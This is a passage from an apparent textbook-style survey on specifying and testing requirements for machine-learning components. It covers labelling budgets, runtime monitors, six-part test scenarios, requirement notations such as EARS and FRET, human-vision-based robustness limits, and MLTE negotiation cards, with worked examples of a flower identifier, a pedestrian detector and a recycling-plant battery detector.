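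Tight budgets make labelling problems worse. One company cut its manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%, and an interviewee said that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. These are individual recollections, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. The participants recommended testing guidelines with labellers before full use, sending unclear cases to domain experts and recording which version of the guidelines each batch followed.

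None of these studies tested whether such measures improve the labels or the model. Peng and colleagues checked their method against the 18 types of labelling error in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). By their own assessment, their card addresses 29 of the 44 underlying causes, but they had not yet tried the method in a working labelling project.

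### Situations that nobody listed

An engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that cars "will end up in situations that no one could predict". If so, neither a list of conditions nor a dataset can cover every situation.

A team can still estimate how often something new will turn up. Suppose it sorts 10,000 encounters with pedestrians into kinds, and 30 kinds occur exactly once. By the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, the chance that the next encounter is of a kind not yet seen is about 30 / 10,000, or 0.3%. That is too much to ignore when the limit on late or missing reports is 0.8%. The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts the encounters, and it no longer applies if the car moves to a different city.

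The usual reply to the objection is that a system does not have to handle every situation if it can detect that it has left its stated conditions. Ashmore and colleagues describe a monitor that does this by checking the surroundings against the assumptions made during development. The monitor's requirements have to state how quickly it must react and how often it may raise a false alarm. Practitioners find both monitors and training data hard to specify. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) identifies 17 underlying challenges, based on ten interviews.

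A monitor's false alarms can easily outnumber its correct ones. Suppose 1% of images fall outside the stated conditions, and the monitor rejects 95% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 images, it correctly rejects 95 and needlessly rejects 198. The system also needs something safe to do after a rejection. The Thai clinics could send the patient to a specialist, but a car has no safe fallback if it detects a problem only a second before a collision.

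Monitoring works best when a separate instrument can measure the condition. A light sensor, for example, can detect darkness without recognising anything in the image. But the car cannot identify a pedestrian as unfamiliar without first detecting the pedestrian. A program that compares images with the training data can help, but it may reject people the car needs to detect, as SMIRK's safety cage did with the construction worker. It therefore seems safest to exclude only conditions that the system can check independently, and to require the component to handle the rest. By this rule, Uber could exclude heavy rain if the car had a rain sensor, but not people who cross away from a crosswalk.

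## Writing requirements that can be tested

A team can know the tolerable error rate, the operating conditions and the definition of a pedestrian, and still write a vague requirement such as "the model shall be robust". One evaluator might test this with blurred images and another with images that an attacker has altered, and the requirement allows both. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, give two examples from a NASA project in which a neural network helps an aircraft to taxi. The network shall be "robust to small perturbations in the image", and it shall output a "sensible angle". The first requirement does not define "small", but the second defines "sensible" as between -90 and 90 degrees, so any two evaluators would check the angle in the same way.

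### From a vague sentence to a repeatable test

*Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a botanical garden where visitors photograph flowers and a model identifies them. The table shows the requirement "the model shall be robust" rewritten for that garden, with invented figures.

| Addition | Requirement so far | What two evaluators could still do differently |
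|---|---|---|
| None | The model shall be robust | Test blur, darkness or deliberate attacks |
| Condition | The model shall work on photographs that are 500 pixels wide and have a blur of 3 pixels | Use photographs from the garden or from a seed catalogue |
| Population | … that visitors take in the garden, with each species as common as it is among their photographs | Count only the model's first answer, or any of its first five |
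| Metric | … and its first answer shall name the right species | Accept 70% or insist on 95% |
| Threshold | … for at least 90% of the photographs | Pass or fail a model that gets 183 of 200 right |
| Required confidence | … and the test shall show this with 95% confidence | Very little |

The condition includes the image's width because a 3-pixel blur would ruin a thumbnail but hardly show in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide.

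The last row matters because 183 out of 200 is 91.5%, which is above the threshold, but a model whose true rate is just under 90% would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time. An evaluator who only compares the two percentages will pass the model, while one who needs 95% confidence will fail it. The later section on testing covers how many photographs the test would need.

The word "confidence" can be ambiguous in a requirement. Mavridou and colleagues reviewed 770 requirements from missions and industrial case studies that use AI. One common pattern requires the software to estimate a parameter to within ±X "with a Y% confidence". This could mean that Y% of the estimates must fall within the margin, or that the test must have at most a (100 − Y)% chance of passing a bad component. The word can also be confused with the confidence score that many models attach to each output.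 It is safer to state the required rate and the confidence of the test separately.

### The six-part scenario

Software architects use quality attribute scenarios to describe needs such as speed and security so that others can test them. A scenario has six parts, and Brower-Sinning and colleagues show how each part of a scenario for a learned model leads to part of a test case. The table shows this for their requirement that the model work equally well everywhere in the garden.

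| Part | Meaning | In the garden | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | What arrives | A photograph of a flower | Data: photographs of flowers, grouped by garden section |
| Source | Where it comes from | Any section of the garden | Data source: photographs from every section |
| Environment | The circumstances | Normal operation | Context: normal operation |
| Artifact | What receives the stimulus | The model | Always the model under test |
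| Response | What should happen | The model identifies the flower | Measurement: accuracy in each section |
| Response measure | How to judge the response | Correct at least 90% of the time | Pass condition: at least 0.9 in each section |

Grouping by section makes this a fairness requirement, because a high average for the whole garden could hide poor results in one section. In the scenario, the images should be representative of the "garden section population", which could mean the plants that grow there or the photographs that visitors take. Suppose the model identifies 95% of the common succulents, which make up 80% of the plants, and 70% of the showy ones. Its accuracy weighted by plants is 90%, but if half of the photographs are of showy plants, its accuracy weighted by photographs is 82.5%.

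The blur scenario requires the model to identify the flower in a photograph that is "a bit blurry" as often as in a sharp one. To test this, the evaluator uses image-editing software to make three blurred copies of the test set, with minimal, intermediate and maximal blur. The scenario gives no figure for the maximum, so evaluators working from it alone could choose very different amounts. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference in accuracy between blurred and sharp images, which is also a weak condition, as the section on testing explains. The requirement is only relative, so a model that identifies 60% of flowers in both kinds of photograph would meet it.

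The garden also lends visitors cheap devices with 512 MB of memory and 128 GB of disk space. The scenario requires the model to run on them without errors caused by a lack of resources. In the test, the model processes the ordinary test images on the device and must use no more than 30% of the processor and stay within the device's memory and disk space. The evaluator measures processor and memory use with standard system commands, and disk use by adding up file sizes.

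This is the easiest of the three scenarios to test, but its limits could be better. The processor limit is meant to ensure a reasonable response time, but a program can use 30% of a processor and still take a minute to answer. A response-time limit in seconds would test what visitors notice. The memory limit is the device's entire memory, so a model that uses 500 MB would pass and leave only 12 MB for the operating system and the app. If those need 200 MB, the model's limit should be 312 MB.

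Another scenario exists only because the loan devices sometimes lose one of the three colour channels. A data scientist with a clean dataset would have no reason to test for that, but whoever repairs the devices would know about it. Some scenarios need no dataset. For example, if the stimulus is a request to change the model, the response measure can be the time the change takes.

Rewriting a vague word as a scenario also narrows its meaning. Brower-Sinning and colleagues rewrite "The system shall be secure" as a requirement that the system grant access only to registered users. A tester can check this, but a system that passes could still let in a thief with a registered user's password. Words like "secure" and "robust" therefore usually need several scenarios, and the team should keep the original sentence so that others can judge what the scenarios leave out.

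The method is part of MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation), a process and tool for testing models. Several teams in one organisation adopted it because many of their models were failing during integration and use. Brower-Sinning and colleagues report that the teams identified more of the relevant requirements and caught failures during testing that they would otherwise have found in production. However, the researchers developed the method themselves and give no counts of failures before and after the teams adopted it.

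### One requirement in four notations

Scenarios organise the content of a requirement but leave the wording free. Controlled-language templates restrict the wording. EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax) has a few sentence patterns, each with its own keyword except the one for requirements that always apply. "When" introduces an event, "while" a state, "if … then" unwanted behaviour, and "where" an optional feature. *Requirements Engineering I* (Glinz, 2021) illustrates the patterns with aircraft engines. Rupp's template has separate patterns for functions and properties. Volere is a form with fields for the reason, the acceptance criterion and other details. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) uses a restricted English called FRETish, which it translates into logical formulas.

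Here is the requirement from the braking example in each of them:

| Notation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| EARS | While the car is within its operating conditions, when a pedestrian becomes visible in its path, the detector shall report the pedestrian within 13 frames in at least 99.2% of approaches. |
| Rupp | As soon as a pedestrian becomes visible in the car's path, the detector shall report the pedestrian to the brake controller. The share of approaches with a report within 13 frames shall be at least 99.2%. |
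| Volere | *Description:* The detector reports pedestrians in time for the car to stop. *Rationale:* At most 1% of approaches may end in a collision, and other faults use up 0.2 points. *Acceptance criterion:* A report within 13 frames in at least 99.2% of approaches. *Dependencies:* Dry road, at most 50 km/h, pedestrian visible from 40 m. |
| FRETish | in operating_conditions upon pedestrian_visible Detector shall with probability >= 0.992 within 12 ticks satisfy pedestrian_reported |

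EARS and Rupp's template make clear when the detector must act and what it must do. Neither has a dedicated place for the population or the confidence of the test, so a writer can follow either one and still omit both. Volere has no field for them either, but its acceptance criterion prompts the writer to think about the test, and it is the only one of the four with a place for the reason behind the requirement.

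*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* compared the three templates on 20 model cards and datasheets (standard descriptions of datasets). The researchers tried to rewrite every relevant sentence as a requirement. EARS could express 37% to 79% of these sentences, depending on the document, and Rupp's template 41% to 80%. Both had trouble with known limitations, such as the fact that the developers of the language model Llama 2 had tested it only in English. Rupp's template did slightly better partly because it allows "should" and "may", while EARS allows only "shall".

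The researchers could fit everything into Volere only because it let them file sentences that were not requirements as "external factors". In one model card, these made up 77% of the relevant sentences. Volere's categories also fit learned components badly. For example, the researchers classified both a limit on the sources of training data and a rule about evaluation metrics as a "solution constraint".

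A template can also make a fact look like a requirement. In one of the study's EARS sentences, the model "shall be a 1.3B parameter Transformer model trained with human feedback". An evaluator could check this, but it only describes what the developers had already built and gives no reason why a system would need it.

### What formal notation adds

FRET can express rates because of an extension that Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added to the tool. A requirement now has seven fields: scope, condition, component, "shall", probability, timing and response. Let v mean that a pedestrian is visible and r that the detector reports the pedestrian. Without the scope, the requirement in the table becomes

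P≥1[ G((¬v ∧ X v) ⇒ X P≥0.992[F≤12 r]) ∧ (v ⇒ P≥0.992[F≤12 r]) ]

G means "at every time step", X "at the next step", F≤12 "now or within 12 steps", and P≥0.992 "with a probability of at least 0.992". In words, whenever a pedestrian comes into view or is in view at the start, the chance of a report within 12 steps is at least 99.2%.

Writing the formula settles several questions that the English sentence leaves open:

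- **Counting frames.** FRET counts from zero, so "within 13 ticks" would allow 14 frames, including the one in which the pedestrian appears. If that frame is the first of the 13, the limit has to be 12 ticks.
- **Reporting once or repeatedly.** "Upon" starts the clock only when a pedestrian comes into view. "Whenever" would start it again in every frame in which the pedestrian is visible, so the detector would have to keep reporting.
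- **Leaving out the time limit.** FRET then assumes "eventually", and a detector that reports the pedestrian after the collision would meet the requirement.

Mavridou and colleagues put the probability in a requirement after the condition, because a probability placed first would cover the whole sentence, including the condition. Suppose a pedestrian appears on only 0.5% of drives. A detector that never reports anyone would then satisfy "with probability at least 0.992, if a pedestrian appears, the detector reports them", because no pedestrian appears on 99.5% of drives. An English requirement that the detector be right "on 99.2% of drives" has the same flaw.

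They could express 334 of 391 probabilistic requirements, most of which came from earlier research. The 334 include all 21 requirements from an aviation company's system for taxiing, take-off and landing. They could not express a limit on the chance that a queue fills up between 0.5 and 2 time units from now, because FRET's time limits have to start at zero. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) notes that FRETish also lacks quantifiers such as "for every". The braking requirement therefore does not apply to each pedestrian separately. If a second pedestrian steps out while the first is still in view, "pedestrian_visible" is already true, so the clock does not start again and the detector could miss the second person and still meet the requirement.

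The more serious difficulty for learned components is that the formula does not define its basic terms. FRET treats "pedestrian_visible" as true or false, so the labelling guide still has to define it. One of the aviation requirements is that the estimate shall equal the true value whenever conditions are ideal. An evaluator would need a definition of "ideal" and, for most measurements, a margin of error.

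The tools that check these formulas also work on a mathematical model of the system, with the probability of each event already entered. They can show that a detector with a given miss rate would make the whole system safe enough, but somebody has to measure that miss rate by testing the trained component.

The notation also does not protect against a wrong number. In another of the published aviation requirements, the English version requires detection of runway intrusions with a probability above "0.99%", which a detector that missed 98 intrusions out of 100 would satisfy. The FRETish version requires a probability above 0.9999.

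Formalising the 21 aviation requirements took about 30 hours of discussion with the company, whose expert already knew formal logic. That effort seems worthwhile when timing and modes are complicated, as in an aircraft. For the flower identifier, a scenario with a clear population and pass condition would be enough.

### Requirements relative to human perception

None of these notations helps choose limits like the 3-pixel blur in the garden example. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes using human vision to set them. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the component's either.

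They first needed a measure of how much an image has changed. The setting of the image-editing software will not do, because brightening a dark photograph may help people to see a car, whereas brightening a pale one may hide it. They define the visual change between an original image x and a changed image x′ as

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1, and otherwise 1 − VIF(x, x′)

VSNR and VIF are existing measures of image quality. VSNR is infinite if people cannot see the change. VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information remains, and is above 1 if the change improves the image. A visual change of 0 therefore means no visible loss, and 1 means nothing useful is left.

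They then define two kinds of requirement. **Correctness-preservation** means that the component performs at least as well on changed images as on the originals, up to a limit t_c on the visual change:

m(f, f\*, P_{T,t_c}) ≥ m(f, f\*, P_X)

Here f is the component, f\* gives the correct labels, m is a performance measure such as accuracy, P_X stands for the original images, and P_{T,t_c} stands for the changed images with Δv ≤ t_c.

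**Prediction-preservation** means that the component keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, up to a limit t_p:

s(f, P_{T,t_p}) ≥ s(f, P_{T,ε})

Here, s is the share of images for which the answer is the same before and after the change. The right-hand side is that share for images with hardly any change (Δv ≤ ε). This requirement can be checked without labels, so a team can also test it on images from the field.

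In a small example with three photographs and six brightened copies, a model recognised a third of the originals and a third of the copies, which satisfies correctness-preservation. It failed prediction-preservation because its answer changed for one of the six copies, though not for any of the three that were only slightly brightened. Since a model can satisfy correctness-preservation while being wrong two-thirds of the time, a team would also need to specify a minimum accuracy.

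Hu and colleagues found the limits by showing about 2,000 online participants images for 0.2 seconds each and asking them to choose "car" or "not car". They sorted the images by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84 and their consistency up to 0.91. The resulting requirements are that frost shall not reduce the component's accuracy at visual changes up to 0.84, or the consistency of its answers at visual changes up to 0.91.

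These limits apply only to images similar to those tested. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures, both frost limits were 0.61. The limits also depend on the experiment. With more participants, a smaller drop would have been statistically significant, so the limits would probably have been lower. With more than 0.2 seconds to look, people might have coped with more frost. For brightness, the paper gives limits of 0.8 and 0.86 in the text but 0.87 for both in a table, so two evaluators could still run different tests.

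Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This reflects the pass condition at least as much as the models. ResNet50 correctly classified 99.53% of clean images and 99.08% of images with added noise. Given the uncertainty in the test, it would have had to score about 1.0 point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones to pass. A perfect score would have been only 0.47 points higher, and although it would also have reduced the uncertainty, the reduction probably wouldn't have been enough. The other models also scored over 99% on clean images, so they too had less than 1 point of room to improve. A requirement that allowed accuracy to fall by up to 2 points would have been achievable, and ResNet50 would have met it for noise.

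Those models are now old, and later comparisons with people give different answers. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 14 kinds of image damage with 7,718 participants and 16 categories. No model matched people over the whole range from no visual change to total loss. They score each model by

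HMRI = 1 − A_{h>m} / A_h

where A_h is people's average performance over the range and A_{h>m} is their average lead over the model, counting only the levels of damage at which they do better. If people average 80% and their lead averages 8 points, the score is 0.9. A team could set a minimum for this score, which would avoid having to choose a cut-off such as 0.84.

By 2025 the best models had caught up with humans on at least some tests. Images from the web, which many models are trained on, already include plenty of blur and noise, so Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) made six artificial distortions that are rare online for *LAION-C*. The best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human observers, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each image.

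*GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 open models that answer questions about videos. Obstructed glass reduced accuracy most for all 23, and poor focus came second for 22. A requirement for a camera behind a windscreen should therefore name dirt on the glass, not just ask for a good average across many kinds of image damage.

If models outperform people, human performance becomes a minimum requirement and may be too lenient. People see badly in thick fog, so the human limit would require nothing of the component there, even if the car has to drive in fog. The original method also covered only simple tasks such as classification, whereas an emergency braking system also has to locate the pedestrian. *DecompoVision* (2023) extends the method to detecting and outlining objects.

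### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

Precise figures in a requirement can disguise a guess. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) uses FRET to formalise 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to get dressed. The requirement to detect possible collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. "Timely" became 5 ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. The figures came from one expert's experience of dressing experiments in a laboratory.

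A limit of 0.9 allows the robot to miss one possible collision in ten. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, where a researcher can stop the robot, but much less so in a frail person's home. If engineers later prove that the robot's design meets the requirement, their proof will depend on the same guessed limit. But 0.9 is still better than "high", because it is specific enough for a nurse to object to.

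Benchmarks rely on similar choices. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that interpret images and text, counts a failure as severe if accuracy falls by more than a tenth of its value on clean images. This rule is useful for comparing models, but it would not count a drop from 99% to 90% as severe, even though that drop could be disastrous in an emergency brake.

A threshold is justified if somebody can explain what would go wrong if it were lower. The garden's 90% threshold has no stated reason. At 90% accuracy, a visitor who photographs 20 flowers would get two wrong names on average. Garden staff may have no opinion about 90% accuracy, but they can say whether two wrong names per visit are acceptable. If they would accept only one, the threshold should be 95%.

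The conditions in a requirement also need to be justified. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for estimating motion and depth, reports a survey in which people saw five kinds of image damage at three strengths each and chose the strength that looked most reasonable. On average, 87% chose the one used in the benchmark. This supports the claim that the images look realistic, but not the claim that a camera will often meet such conditions. For the garden, it would be better to collect a few hundred visitors' photographs, measure the blur and set the limit to cover, say, 95% of them.

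If the garden's model is clearly above 97% in every section, the team does not need to choose between a threshold of 90% and one of 95%. If it scores 92%, that choice decides whether it passes, so the team should ask the staff which threshold they need and why. It is best to ask before the test, because people who already know the score will be tempted to choose a threshold just below it.

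## Documents that carry requirements to evaluators

The person who tests a model often did not attend the meetings where others chose its thresholds. Suppose an evaluator receives the botanical garden's flower identifier and a note that it must name 95% of flowers correctly. To test it and interpret the result, the evaluator needs five things in writing:

- the requirement, including its population, conditions and pass condition
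- its source in the system, here the staff's view that one wrong name per visit is acceptable
- the environment assumptions, such as that a visitor photographs about 20 flowers
- the test that checks it, with the data and code
- the result, and the version of the model that produced it

The evaluator needs to know the source of the requirement to tell whether a score of 94% is a serious failure or a slight shortfall. The document also needs to state the assumptions, because otherwise nobody will reconsider the threshold when visitors start to photograph 60 flowers each.

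Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, studied which information goes missing by asking 20 practitioners for examples of "mismatch", meaning harm caused by a wrong assumption about part of the system. They collected 140 examples in the interviews and traced them to 232 pieces of information that nobody had passed on. Of these, 36% concerned the trained model, and 15% concerned the model's task and purpose, including the business goal and the criteria for accepting the model. Within the trained-model group, the most common gaps were test cases and test data, and specifications or programming interfaces, at 17% each.

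Some data scientists provided test data, but software engineers often could not build adequate tests from it. The data included exact outputs instead of the acceptable ranges the engineers needed, and it lacked faulty inputs and inputs unlike the training data. Exact outputs are a problem because a model's scores can change slightly when it is moved to another programming language or processor. A test that expects a score of 0.8731 for "rose" fails if the model outputs 0.8730, even though the visitor sees the right name.

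The study counted only problems that shared information would have prevented, so it cannot show what proportion of all failures better documents would prevent. Most interviewees were data scientists, and all were existing contacts of the researchers.

### The chain of records in MLTE

MLTE, the testing process introduced in the previous section, keeps most of this information in linked records. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, developed it with the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. According to MLTE's user guide, the records fit together like this:

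| Record | Contents | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation card | Goals, risks, data, hardware, and requirements written as six-part scenarios | Each scenario has an ID |
| Test suite | Test cases, each with a goal, a threshold and optionally the code that takes the measurement | Each test case lists the IDs of the scenarios it checks |
| Evidence | The output of each measurement, stored under the model's name and version | Has the same identifier as the test case |
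| Test results | The outcome of comparing the evidence with the thresholds | Has an identifier that the report uses |
| Report | Test results, comments and parts of the card | |

System owners, software engineers and data scientists first meet to fill in as much of the card as they can. The developers then train a model and run initial tests, which are usually short and cover accuracy or a similar measure. If the model does not exceed the agreed baseline, they check whether anything on the card has to change, retrain the model and test it again.

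Once the model exceeds the baseline, everyone negotiates again and adds requirements that depend on the rest of the system, such as robustness, fairness and running costs. The developers write tests for these and run a second, longer round of testing. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) explains that the process includes two negotiations because performance goals often change while developers are still exploring what a model can do.

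A model that succeeds in the first round may still not be acceptable. In an example from MLTE's description of the card, a voice-matching model has a target of over 90% accuracy and a baseline of about 60%, which is how well people do. A model with 70% accuracy would beat the baseline but fall well short of the target.

If stakeholders are unhappy with the final results, they negotiate again. MLTE's documentation says they should consider whether the requirements are realistic, whether the developers need to experiment more, and whether the results have revealed new requirements. The card has no field for the reason behind a change, so a team that lowers a threshold should record the old value and the reason elsewhere.

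The stored code, data and results also let other people repeat the tests. *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models* (Lewis, 2024) gives the example of US defence projects, where the contractor, the government's developmental testers and its operational testers work separately. It proposes that government testers rerun and extend the contractor's tests instead of starting without them. The team can also rerun the tests whenever it updates the model.

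### A sample negotiation card

The table below shows the card filled in for an invented component at a recycling plant. A camera photographs each item on a conveyor belt, and the component flags loose batteries, which can start a fire in the shredder. The rows cover all the card's fields, with some combined.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **System** | |
| Goal | At most one battery an hour reaches the shredder |
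| Metric and baseline | At least 90% of batteries removed; workers now remove 60% by hand |
| Problem type and task | Classification: decide whether each item is a battery |
| Usage context | An air jet blows flagged items off the belt, and one worker checks them |
| Risk of a false positive | The worker has more items to check and can manage only 60 an hour |
| Risk of a false negative | A battery catches fire in the shredder |
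| Other risks | Dust on the lens hides every battery at once |
| **Data** (repeated for each dataset) | |
| Description, purpose and source | 200,000 photographs from the plant's own belt, for training and testing |
| Classification, access, rights and policies | Confidential; on the plant's server; for this project only; delete any image that shows a worker |
| Labels and distribution | Battery 5%, other 95% |
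| Labelling method | Two workers label each image separately, and a supervisor settles disagreements |
| Schema | Photograph: never missing. Belt speed: 0 to 2 m/s, where 0 means that the belt has stopped |
| **Model** | |
| Source | A public image classifier, trained further on the plant's photographs |
| Development resources | One graphics processor, 64 GB of memory, 1 TB of storage |
| Deployment platform and mechanism | A computer beside the belt, which signals the jet's controller |
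| Input and output | One photograph per item; "battery" or "other", with the item's position |
| Production resources | Four processor cores, 8 GB of memory, no graphics processor |
| **System requirements** | |
| R1: functional correctness | When the camera sends a photograph of a battery during normal operation, the component flags it within 0.5 seconds at least 95% of the time |
| R2: functional correctness | When the camera sends a photograph of any other item during normal operation, the component flags it at most 0.25% of the time |

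On the real card, R1 and R2 would each have separate fields for the stimulus, source, environment, response and response measure. The software combines these into a sentence.

The figures in R1 and R2 come from the plant. The belt carries 20,000 items an hour, of which 10 are batteries. The jet hits 95% of the items the component flags. If the component flags 95% of batteries, the two together remove about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), and about one battery an hour gets through. The worker can check 60 items an hour. Ten of those may be batteries, which leaves room for 50 false alarms among the 19,990 other items, or 0.25%. The camera is 1.5 m before the jet and the belt moves at 2 m/s, so an item reaches the jet 0.75 seconds after it passes the camera. The jet needs 0.25 seconds to open, which leaves 0.5 seconds for the component.

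The card has no obvious place for this reasoning. It has fields for goals and for requirements, but none that links R1 to the goal it serves. Its "environment" field is for circumstances such as normal operation, and there is no field for environment assumptions. Now suppose the plant speeds the belt up to 2.5 m/s. The component then has only 0.35 seconds, but a model that takes 0.45 seconds still meets R1, and batteries will pass the jet before it opens. A team that uses the card could prevent this by adding a short table:

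| ID | Source | Assumptions | Test | Result for version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | One battery an hour at the shredder; the jet hits 95% of flagged items | Belt at 2 m/s; 10 batteries an hour; waste spread in a single layer | T1: 600 new photographs of batteries, on the plant's computer | 580 flagged in time (96.7%): pass |
| R2 | One worker checks 60 items an hour | 20,000 items an hour | T2: 20,000 new photographs of other items, on the same computer | 70 flagged (0.35%): fail |

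Because the component failed R2, the team has to return to the negotiation. At this rate, the worker would have to check about 80 items an hour. The developers could make the component flag fewer items, which would reduce the margin on R1, or the plant could pay for more of a second worker's time. If somebody just changes 0.25% to 0.35% on the card, the next report will record a pass, but a quarter of the flagged items will still go unchecked because the worker won't have time for them.

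Filling in every field does not make a requirement testable. One of MLTE's examples limits the time to process an audio recording to 5 seconds but gives no length for the recording. The user guide's sample test case only compares the measured accuracy with 0.98, so a model whose true accuracy is slightly lower could pass by luck. To guard against this, the measurement could return the lower end of a confidence interval, which the section on testing explains.

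### What users said about MLTE

Brower-Sinning and colleagues report that the organisation that adopted MLTE mostly builds computer vision and prediction models for systems used in the field. Its developers and product owners said that, besides helping them find more requirements and catch failures earlier, MLTE made data scientists think beyond model accuracy and made test code easier to write and reuse. Lewis describes "very positive feedback and results" from the Army centre, which helped develop the tool.

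MLTE's developers reported all of this feedback, but they do not say how many users they asked or whether any had complaints. Maffey and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had not yet completed an empirical evaluation, and the later reports include no controlled comparison. The organisation blamed its earlier failures on having no systematic way to test models, so almost any systematic process might have helped. To find out whether the card itself makes a difference, researchers would need to compare it with something simpler, such as a shared list of requirements and tests.

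### Model cards and datasheets

Many teams already publish model cards and datasheets, and an evaluator may receive nothing else. Maffey and colleagues object that these documents focus on models and datasets rather than the requirements they must meet. A model card for the battery detector might report that it found 96.7% of batteries in a test. Readers could not tell from that figure whether the plant needed 90% or 99%.

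These documents still contain much that is relevant to requirements. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) examined ten model cards and ten datasheets, 1,386 sentences by their published counts. They used ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for requirements engineering, to decide which sentences were relevant to requirements. On average, 83% of the sentences in a model card and 88% of those in a datasheet were relevant. The share ranged from 70% to 95% for model cards and from 84% to 92% for datasheets.

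These figures do not mean that more than four-fifths of the sentences are requirements, because the researchers also counted descriptions of what a model can do, its limitations and how its developers evaluated it. Many of these descriptions do not fit EARS or Rupp's template. The researchers looked for good examples by searching for papers that cite the original proposals for model cards and datasheets, so ordinary documents probably contain less of this material. The first author did the sorting, and the other two each checked a tenth of it. In their final check, they disagreed with 3% and 5% of the requirements.

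Some of the extracted sentences would be useful to an evaluator. The model card for a face detector gives the exact dimensions of the images the detector accepts, which an engineer can compare with the camera's output. The datasheet for a collection of product reviews states that the dataset will remain intact even if Yelp removes the original reviews. A team that plans to retrain its model on the same data would rely on that assumption.

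Other sentences are repetitive. A datasheet for chest X-rays states in several ways that radiologists labelled the images, and an evaluator who turned each statement into a requirement would test the same thing several times. The level of detail also varies, from broad aims to design decisions that no user would care about. These documents therefore seem best used as a source of questions. For each relevant sentence, the evaluator can ask the system's owner whether the system needs the property and why, and record a requirement only if the owner confirms the need.

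*Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) recommends documenting the tests themselves on "evaluation cards", which record why the designers chose a test, what they gave up by choosing it, and its known flaws and biases. For the battery detector, an evaluation card could disclose that all the test photographs date from summer, when the light is better. The card would supplement the negotiation card rather than replace it, because a well-documented test can still check the wrong requirement.

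### Descriptions that a program can compare

People have to read all of these documents to notice that two of them conflict. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute wanted a program to do some of this work. *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems* (2019) proposed machine-readable "descriptors", standard forms that describe each part of a system. The descriptors were meant partly to prevent systems from failing because developers could not repeat the tests done during training. The interviews described earlier then showed what the descriptors should contain.

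The Software Engineering Institute's *TEC*, a free tool for detecting mismatches, uses eight descriptors:

| Descriptor | What it describes |
|---|---|
| System context | Goals, task, success criteria, use and risks |
| Raw data | The unprocessed sources of the training data |
| Training data | The data used to train the model |
| Data pipeline | The code that prepares data for the model |
| Trained model | The model that will go into the product |
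| Development environment | The computers and software used to integrate and test the component |
| Production environment | The computers on which the component will run |
| Production data | The data that the component will process in use |

Lewis and colleagues planned to write each kind of mismatch as a rule about the entries. For example, the data pipeline and the model together must not need more memory than the production machine has. If the pipeline needs 3 GB and the model needs 6 GB, but the plant's computer has 8 GB, a program can report the conflict before anyone installs the component. A similar rule would have detected the Brazilian team's missing graphics processors.

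Rules about data are harder to get right. The researchers suggest using a chi-square test, a standard statistical test, to check whether the training data and the data in use have the same distribution. For the battery detector, this rule would raise an alarm every time, because batteries make up 5% of the dataset but only 0.05% of the items on the belt. The team deliberately collected extra examples of batteries. It would have to record which differences are intentional, or people would learn to ignore the alarm.

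Rules also cannot compare blank entries, and a business goal is harder to compare than an amount of memory. The 2021 paper left testing the descriptors in industry for later. The Software Engineering Institute has since built TEC into MLTE, according to its *New SEI Tool Enhances Machine Learning Model Test and Evaluation* (2024).

### A template for single requirements

A team that does not want to adopt a whole process can use a form for one requirement at a time. Bajraktari, Krause and Kücherer, in *Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, designed one at the German IT company adesso SE, where staff complained that they had no consistent format and that missing details caused problems later. The template has fields for:

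- an identifier and a sentence that states the goal
- a list of acceptance criteria
- the type of quality, such as reliability or latency
- the part it applies to: training data, algorithm, model or whole system
- the priority and the reason for it
- the status, the person responsible and any notes

Their example is a requirement for "high-quality" training data in a system that predicts which vehicles in a fleet need maintenance. It has three acceptance criteria. The team must remove all duplicates. The numbers of vehicles that do and do not need maintenance may differ by at most 15%. Somebody must check at least 10% of the labels by hand, and 95% of those must be right.

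These criteria are much easier to test than "high-quality", but two evaluators could still disagree. If the dataset has 550 vehicles in one class and 450 in the other, the difference is 10% of the whole dataset but 22% of the smaller class. The reason given for the priority, that poor training data lead to wrong predictions, explains why labels matter but not why 95% of them is enough. Like MLTE's card, the template has no separate field for environment assumptions. It also has none for the test or its result.

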